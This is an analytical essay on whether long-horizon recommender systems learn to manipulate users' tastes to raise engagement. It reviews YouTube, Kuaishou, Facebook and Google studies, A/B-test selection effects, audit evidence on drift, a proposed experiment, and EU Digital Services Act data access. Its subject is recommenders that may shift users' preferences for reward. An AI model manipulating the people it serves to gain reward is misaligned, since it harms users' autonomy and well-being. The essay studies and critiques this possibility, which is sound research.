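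A recommender with a long horizon still has to learn which strategies work, mainly from records of what earlier recommenders did. Chen and colleagues could not let their model learn by interacting with users in real time. They collected data every few hours, much of it from other recommenders that followed quite different rules.

The usual remedy is to give more weight to recorded choices that the new model would make more often than the old models did. But these weights multiply over a sequence. If the new model would choose each of ten videos twice as often, a record of all ten gets a weight of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, so a few such records can dominate the training. Chen and colleagues therefore corrected only for the current choice, not for later ones, and capped the weight at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%.

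This shortcut makes a strategy with several steps harder to learn. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, showing left-wing users right-wing articles increased reward because the recommender then showed them left-wing ones. A model trained with the shortcut would credit a right-wing article with what happened next under the old recommenders. If those recommenders did not follow up with enough left-wing articles, the logs would contain only part of the gain. Matveev and colleagues estimated that correcting for several steps at once produced more reward than correcting for one, so engineers may be able to reduce this problem.

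The records also contain few examples of recommendations that go against a user's apparent taste. Chen and colleagues rejected purely random exploration because it would probably have produced inappropriate recommendations on YouTube. Their system instead picked some videos at random from those it already rated highly. This is sensible for users, but it makes the system less likely to find a strategy that loses clicks at first.

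A system can partly overcome these limits by retraining on its own results. In one test at Facebook, a new notification system at first did no better than the old one, then overtook it as engineers retrained it daily on data from people who had received its notifications.

Delayed rewards add noise. Cai and colleagues explain that whether someone returns to the app depends on many things besides the recommendations, including news events and the day of the week. Very active users come back quickly whatever they see, so the researchers trained separate systems for users with high and low activity. The reward usually arrives hours or days later, by which time the system may have changed. A single return is also the feedback for every video in the session, so a video that slightly changed someone's taste would have little effect on the reward.

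### Live tests as an outer loop

Companies shape recommenders through live experiments as well as training. In these experiments, known as A/B tests, they compare new versions with old ones and keep the versions that do better. Collis reports in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of these tests every day. Even if every version is myopic, this selection could favor the ones that happen to change users in profitable ways.

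Kuaishou's papers show which outcomes count as success in such tests. *SWIM* (2026) reports a seven-day test on 5% of the main feed's traffic, in which a new method for ordering videos increased time in the app by 0.351% and a seven-day measure of retention by 0.048%. *ConAlign* (2026), tested on 10% of users, calls the same seven-day measure the core retention metric. *SaFRO* (2026), on Kuaishou's video search, also evaluates its method with a simulator that predicts whether users will return the next day. Choosing methods through such tests optimizes for outcomes further ahead than the next click, but often only by days.

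The length of a test affects which versions of a recommender a company keeps. Suppose a new version immediately loses 0.2% of watch time, then gains 0.05 percentage points a week as it changes people's tastes. After one week it is still 0.15% behind, and the company rejects it. It would have broken even after four weeks and been almost 2% ahead after ten months, but few versions that start badly are tested that long. A version that changed tastes at the same rate without the initial loss would be 0.05% ahead after a week, which is half the difference in time spent that the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) treats as statistically significant. Short tests therefore favor a version for changing users mainly when the change is quick and engagement doesn't fall at first.

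Some companies measure the effects of changes for longer. *KuaFu* reports a launch that expanded from 1% to all of the traffic over four weeks, after which 5% of visitors stayed on the old system for another ten months. Sales were 1.37% higher with the new system. The company had already adopted it, so the only decision the long comparison could still inform was whether to reverse the launch. Facebook's long-term control group is excluded from many changes at once, according to Collis, so it is useful for measuring their combined effect but not for choosing between them.

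#### When Google selected for changes in users

Google has documented measuring how its own system changed users and then optimizing for that change. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) studied whether the ads in Google's search results made people more or less willing to click on later ads. An ordinary test could not answer this, because a difference in clicks might come from the current ads or from a change in users caused by earlier ones.

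After the test ended, the researchers showed both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference had to come from what people had seen before. To follow the change as it happened, they also showed the new ads to a second group made up of different people each day. On any given day, this temporary group and the permanent one saw the same kinds of ads, but the permanent group had seen them for weeks, while people in the temporary group had almost always seen the old ones before that day.

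The studies, which usually lasted about three months, found that people's willingness to click gradually settled at a new level, higher after good ads and lower after poor ones. Google used the results to build a long-term measure for judging new versions. In 2011, it also changed the formula that ranks ads to account for how showing an ad would affect users later. On phones, where the effect was strong, Google cut the number of ads by about half over two years. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) concludes that satisfying users also makes business sense.

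Google's deployed ad system came to favor some ads because of the lasting change they cause in users, but it did so because people discovered the effect and wrote it into the system's objective. The change may have been in users' beliefs rather than their preferences, since someone who finds several useful ads will reasonably expect the next one to be useful. The effect also gave Google a reason to show fewer and better ads. The case shows that a company can select for slow changes in its users if it measures them, but it doesn't show that a recommender will find those changes unaided.

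#### How far the comparison with population-based training holds

In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, population-based training made myopic learners sacrifice immediate reward because it copied whichever learners did best. Live tests of recommenders are similar in two ways. First, the same people usually stay with the same version throughout a test, so any change a version causes in them affects its own results. Second, successful behavior passes to later versions, because the winning recommender produces most of the data that engineers use to train the next one. At Facebook, each day's training also starts from the previous day's model.

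The selection is much weaker, though, partly because live tests compare fewer versions. The learners in population-based training also varied at random in how they behaved, whereas engineers vary things like a model's structure or the data it uses, which may have nothing to do with how it affects people's tastes. Running thousands of tests a day does not make up for this if most of them concern other parts of the product. Engineers also judge versions by more than one metric. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), for example, reports that a version that increased likes, follows and comments also cut views of newly added videos by 44.7% on Kuaishou's main feed, and describes this as a problem for the platform as a whole.

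Google's temporary groups would also remove the incentive to change users. They work like context swapping, in which learners keep moving between environments so that none benefits from the changes it caused. If a platform judged new versions only on people who switched groups every day, a version could not get better results by changing its users.

A platform could also use Google's method to measure how much of a recommender's advantage comes from its past effects on users. RLUR's lead in app openings took about 100 days to reach its full size. Cai and colleagues attribute this to continued training, but users may also have changed. Kuaishou could have tested for this by giving both groups the same recommender afterward. Any lasting difference would have pointed to something carried over from the earlier period, though not necessarily a change in taste, because the groups' viewing histories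 and followed accounts would also have differed.

### Which systems meet the horizon condition?

In the earlier worked example, a taste-changing item broke even after ten further recommendations if it changed one viewer in twenty, and after a hundred if it changed one in two hundred. RLUR's horizon of 20 sessions is long enough for both, since it covers 1,200 videos if each session contains ten requests of six videos. Within YouTube's window of 4 to 10 hours, a viewer who watches two hours of ten-minute videos sees twelve, which is barely enough in the first case and far too few in the second.

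| System | Horizon in training | Use | Long enough to reward changing tastes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ranking model | Immediate response | Common in production | No |
| YouTube candidate model (Chen and colleagues) | 4 to 10 hours | Production, as one of many | Only for fast or large changes |
| YouTube ranking model with SlateQ | Up to $N$ days, with $N$ and the discounting undisclosed | Three-week test | Possibly |
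| Facebook notifications (Gauci and colleagues) | Undisclosed, with several weeks of data for page managers | Production for some notifications | Probably, but with little control over content |
| Kuaishou's RLUR (Cai and colleagues) | About 20 sessions | Full production | Yes, but with only indirect control over content |
| Kuaishou's OneRec | Follows a ranking model's scores | Production | Not through its reinforcement learning |

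The YouTube papers date from 2018 and 2019, so they do not establish how far ahead its recommender optimized during later audits. Kuaishou's experience shows that a short-video platform can train on return visits at full scale, but not that TikTok does. The discount factor, the time scale and the number of days that training takes into account would settle the question for both audited platforms, but the YouTube researchers left these details out for SlateQ.

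## Does weak drift count against the theory?

Weak drift is good evidence against the claim that today's recommenders generally radicalize their users, but much weaker evidence about whether a recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement would learn to change their preferences. Skeptics and defenders of the theory often disagree because they have different claims in mind.

### The skeptics' case

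Freitas-Groff questioned Russell's argument in 2021. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users' preferences, but doubted that this was happening yet. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be swamped by noise and by the gains from showing people what they already want.

Noise is a bigger obstacle for a recommender that learns from ordinary logs than for a company that runs experiments. A large platform has more than enough users to detect even the small effects in the earlier worked example in an experiment.

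Freitas-Groff developed his point about existing tastes in the discussion under his post. Ozzie Gooen had commented that news organizations seem to change people's preferences, and that recommenders can lead people to news programs. Freitas-Groff replied that such change probably takes prolonged exposure. A recommender that shows someone enough videos to change their preferences also collects clicks on those videos, and he expected these clicks to matter far more than any later change in behavior.

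Suppose 100 political videos get 30 clicks from a viewer and raise the number of clicks on the next 100 recommendations by one. The direct reward is thirty times the gain from changing the viewer. But if 100 cooking videos would also have gotten 30 clicks and left the viewer unchanged, the one extra click makes politics the better choice for the algorithm. If the cooking videos would have gotten 35, cooking is clearly better, with 35 clicks to 31. Freitas-Groff's argument therefore works well for people with clear tastes, and less well for people who like two things about equally.

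A participant called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation for radicalization: people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows them more of it, and this makes them more radical. He asked whether training would have produced a different recommender if extreme content did not make people more predictable, and guessed that it would not, because such content gets clicks right away. His question is close to the comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans use to define user tampering. Under his explanation, the exposure and influence claims still hold, and only the learning claim is false.

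However, weak drift is a problem for this explanation too. If extreme videos reliably got more clicks, even a myopic recommender should show people more and more of them, and most audits have not found this.

### The amplification paradox

One possible reason for weak drift is that most people don't want extreme videos. In earlier research on YouTube, bots that followed recommendations were led toward extreme content, but browsing records suggested that people mostly reached such content in other ways. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) used a small simulation to show how these seemingly contradictory findings could both be true.

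The simulation has 600 users, ranging from left to right, and 600 videos on five political topics. The far-left and far-right videos are worth a lot to a few users and little to everyone else. For each user, the system finds the ten others with the most similar viewing histories and recommends what they watched. It has no information about the videos' content, and it doesn't plan ahead.

In one experiment, new users began with a single video and then picked at random from 20 recommendations at each step, much as a bot might. Wherever they started, the system offered them more and more far-left and far-right videos. For those who began with a far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. (Far-right videos made up 12.5% of the catalog, so the share started near what chance would give.)

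In the other experiment, users were more likely to pick videos that were worth more to them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared these users' choices with what they would have picked from the whole catalog without a recommender. The recommender never led users to watch extreme videos more often than they would have without it, and on average it reduced how often they watched them.

The explanation depends on how few people a topic appeals to, not on how extreme it is. The researchers expect the same pattern for harmless niche subjects such as Japanese carpentry.

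Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an "existence proof". It shows that the two findings can both be true, but they tried only one set of parameters and did not aim to reproduce YouTube. The model also keeps users' preferences fixed. Its users ignore far-right videos because they value them little, whereas the influence claim is that watching a few could make users value them more. The simulation therefore gives a reason not to assume that recommendations that lead bots to far-right videos also radicalize people, but it can't show that people's tastes are stable.

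### What the defenders' replies cost

Defenders of the theory can reply that the recommenders had short horizons, that the audits used insensitive measures, or that preferences change too slowly for an audit to detect. Each reply has some support but weakens another part of the theory.

If the audited recommenders optimized over short horizons, as most ranking models do, the theory roughly predicts weak drift. But a defender who makes this argument gives up the claim that those recommenders learned to manipulate users, including Russell's suggestion that they were already modifying users to increase their reward. The defender can then defend the theory only as a prediction about recommenders with longer horizons.

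The reply about measurement is strongest for the influence claim, because a sock puppet has no preferences to change. But it doesn't show that the true drift is larger than the measured drift. In a simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, users who picked videos at random saw a rise in extreme videos, but users who chose what they liked did not. Audits that use bots can therefore overstate the drift as well as understate it.

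Slow change is plausible too, as the seven-week experiment on X suggests. But slow changes are harder for a recommender to exploit. In the worked example, making the change ten times less likely meant the recommender had to look ten times as far ahead and needed a hundred times as much data. If horizons were short and change is slow, the recommender had little incentive to change its users and little chance of learning how, though it might still change them by accident.

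### Could any result count against the theory?

A defender could use the three replies to explain away almost any audit. A theory that fits every possible result predicts nothing, so skeptics can fairly ask what evidence would change a defender's mind. The answer depends on which version of the theory the defender holds.

| Version of the theory | Effect of weak drift | What else would count against it |
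|---|---|---|
| Today's recommenders generally radicalize their users | Badly damaged, because the usual account requires feeds that become more extreme | Long studies in which users' views become no more extreme than those of a comparison group |
| Today's recommenders have learned to move users toward more profitable tastes | Somewhat damaged, although these tastes could be harmless ones that audits don't look for | Evidence that they never give up engagement now to change users and gain more later |
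| Today's recommenders change tastes as a side effect | Slightly damaged, because a steady feed can also change people | Groups with different feeds making the same choices afterward |
| A long-horizon recommender would have an incentive to change its users | Almost untouched | Evidence that recommendations can't move tastes, or that no reachable taste brings in more engagement |

The incentive version of the theory is consistent with the audits because it is a weak claim. It follows almost directly from its conditions, and it leaves open how many real recommenders meet them and whether a recommender with the incentive would act on it. A defender who relies on this version therefore can't cite it as evidence of what YouTube or TikTok is doing now.

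### How much should weak drift change our minds?

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why the sensitivity of an audit matters so much. Nobody has measured these probabilities. Take the claim that a particular recommender has learned to change its users' tastes, and suppose that before seeing any audits we give it a 30% chance of being true. Suppose also that audits would find weak drift with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. After weak drift is found, the probability of the claim is

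$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.74} \approx 24\%.$$

Weak drift has lowered the probability only a little, because audits would often find it even if the claim were true. Now suppose we had an audit so sensitive that it would find weak drift with probability only 0.1 if the claim were true, and still 0.8 if it were false. The result would be

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.03}{0.59} \approx 5\%.$$

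Several insensitive audits together can be stronger evidence against the theory than one alone, but only if they can fail for different reasons. Five independent audits of the first kind, all finding weak drift, would lower the theory's probability from 30% to about 9%. But if all five used sock puppets for two weeks and looked only for extreme videos, they could all miss the same effect, and the fifth would add very little to the first.

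Defenders of the claim cannot count strong drift as support while dismissing weak drift as irrelevant. If, as above, weak drift has a probability of 0.6 when the claim is true and 0.8 when it is false, strong drift has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and finding it would raise the chance of the claim from 30% to 46%. Weak drift is irrelevant only if it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Strong drift would then be equally likely either way too, so it would not be evidence for the claim.

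### Why strong drift would not prove learning

Even the sensitive audit in the example would leave a lot of doubt if it found strong drift. That result would raise the probability of the learning claim to only about 66%, or to 44% if ordinary feedback loops produced strong drift in half of the cases where the claim is false.

There is good reason to take this possibility seriously. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a myopic recommender moved users in the same direction as one that planned ahead, but less far. The first experiment by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues produced drift even though its users' preferences were fixed. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated feedback loops with several types of recommender in two domains. Each person's consumption became less varied over time under every recommender, regardless of how much users relied on recommendations, although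 heavier reliance could make their consumption more varied at first.

An audit of drift can't confirm or refute the claim that engagement algorithms learn to manipulate preferences. That would take an experiment that changes how far ahead a recommender optimizes engagement and measures the effect on users' preferences.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The experiment outlined earlier would randomly assign users to a recommender trained on immediate responses or to one trained on engagement over several months. The two versions should differ only in this time horizon, and people should use them long enough for their tastes to change. YouTube's three-week test of SlateQ was similar, but it measured engagement, not preferences. Each version should learn only from its own users, because otherwise the short-horizon version would be trained partly on people whose tastes the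 long-horizon version had changed.

#### The same feed for everyone

After several months, the platform would give both groups the same random selection of videos and compare their choices. Any consistent difference would have to come from something people carried over from the earlier period. Freitas-Groff suggested a simpler version in 2021, in which one group uses a recommender and another doesn't. Researchers then put both groups in the same environment to see whether the first has become more predictable.

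To measure predictability, researchers could train a new model on some of each group's choices from the random feed and count how often it predicts the rest correctly. Russell's argument implies that the long-horizon group should be easier to predict. The researchers should also compare the two groups' choices directly, because the groups could like different things but be equally predictable.

This step would not need many people by a platform's standards. If 30% of one group and 32% of the other chose a political video over a cooking video, about 8,400 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference, by the formula used earlier for slow changes, even if each person made only one choice. The random feed should be short, because months of random videos might also change people's tastes.

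A third group that received random or chronological recommendations throughout would help the researchers detect a change that both versions caused equally.

#### Tastes away from the platform

Freitas-Groff noted that his design does not separate preferences from information. The woodworking viewer may choose the Japanese joiner's videos from a random feed only because he has heard of the joiner, while someone in the other group hasn't. Researchers could reduce this problem by surveying both groups outside the app. They would give both groups the same descriptions of videos from channels neither group had seen, then let people choose what to watch.

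Platform records can't replace this step. Stravato Emes (2026) argues in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* that even complete records of what a system did don't show how it affected people. A survey before the experiment would also help, because researchers could compare each person's later choices with their earlier ones.

#### Fewer clicks now, more later

To test whether the long-horizon version gives up clicks now for more later, the researchers would compare the two versions' engagement in the early weeks and toward the end. They could also give both versions the same viewing histories and compare how likely people would be to click on each one's picks. That comparison could use existing records, so no user would have to see the recommendations.

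Reallyeli proposed a narrower test of the same idea. The recommender would choose between an item that is likely to get a click and one that is less likely to get a click but makes the people who do click more polarized. He wasn't sure that natural examples exist, but a platform could look for them among videos it had recommended at random.

An early loss of clicks is not enough to show that a recommender is manipulating preferences, because recommenders also lose clicks when they explore what someone likes. Exploration should become less common as the recommender learns more about a user, so it is a less likely explanation if the recommender keeps losing clicks with people whose tastes it already predicts well.

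| Long-horizon version's engagement | Tastes after the experiment | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower at first, then higher | Different between groups | Supports the learning claim, especially if the later gain comes from people whose tastes changed |
| Lower at first, then higher | Same in both groups | The recommender planned ahead in another way, such as exploring or introducing people to new channels |
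| Never lower | Different between groups | The longer horizon changed people, but perhaps as a side effect |
| Never lower | Same in both groups | Counts against the learning claim for this recommender |

### Who could run it?

Only the platforms could run the full experiment on YouTube or TikTok, because only they can retrain their recommenders and assign people to different versions. Google has already done something like the same-feed step with its search ads, so large companies have the means, but they have less reason to publish an embarrassing result.

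Academic researchers could run a smaller version on a service they control, such as the personalized news newsletter mentioned earlier. They could vary the horizon and survey their readers, although a newsletter gives a recommender far fewer chances to change anyone's tastes than a video app does. Outside researchers can also survey a platform's users about their tastes, but they usually don't know which recommender each person had or what it showed them.

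### What European law lets researchers see

The EU's Digital Services Act could supply some of this information. Its Article 40 covers platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube and TikTok. There were about 25 such platforms by September 2026 (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

Article 40 provides two kinds of access. Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can see on the platform, which is useful for audits, and researchers have begun to enforce it. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give an organization access to public data for research before the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the ruling also lets researchers sue in the country where they are based. But public posts don't show what a recommender offered a particular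 person. The access tools can also be incomplete. Stravato Emes cites analyses in which platforms' research tools left out about 25% of the videos on TikTok's "For You" feed.

Paragraph 4 covers data that is not public and is much more relevant here. Researchers have been able to apply for it since 29 October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what they can request, including:

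- what individual users saw and how they engaged with it
- the data a platform uses to personalize recommendations
- the results of A/B tests

The regulation does not mention discount factors or training horizons, so it is unclear whether a researcher could obtain them. But platforms should supply documentation that explains the data, including descriptions of how their systems are built. They can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds, though these may lead to stricter conditions for access.

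The main limitation is that these rules concern data a platform already has. A platform can object to a request for data that does not exist. Article 40 therefore offers no obvious way to make a platform run the experiment described above, although researchers could request the results if the platform had already run something similar.

Researchers must also show that their project helps to understand or reduce a "systemic risk" in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list these risks, including harm to elections, public health, minors and people's mental well-being. A study of political radicalization would fit easily, but a study of whether TikTok turns people into cooking fans might not, even though the theory covers harmless tastes too.

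#### The first applications

Researchers apply to a national regulator, but the regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland. The decision should normally take no more than 80 working days. If the platform disputes the request, the whole process can take up to 175 working days, or almost nine months, according to Tech Policy Press.

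Early experience suggests that approval is hard to get. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied as soon as the system opened, but the Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria, including data security and the justification for the data requested. The team could not even prove that they were researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving a university's lawyers and data protection staff from the start.

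The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. It lists illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features among the main subjects, but not changes in users' preferences.

If access becomes easier, researchers could survey volunteers' tastes several months apart and request records of what the platform showed them in between. If the platform had been testing recommenders with different horizons, researchers might also be able to learn which version each volunteer had received. But it would be hard to find enough volunteers who had been in the test. If the test covered 1% of users, a group of 50,000 volunteers would include only about 500 of them. With those 500 split equally between two versions, researchers could detect only differences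 of about 0.25 standard deviations or more, which is twice the shift in opinions found on X.
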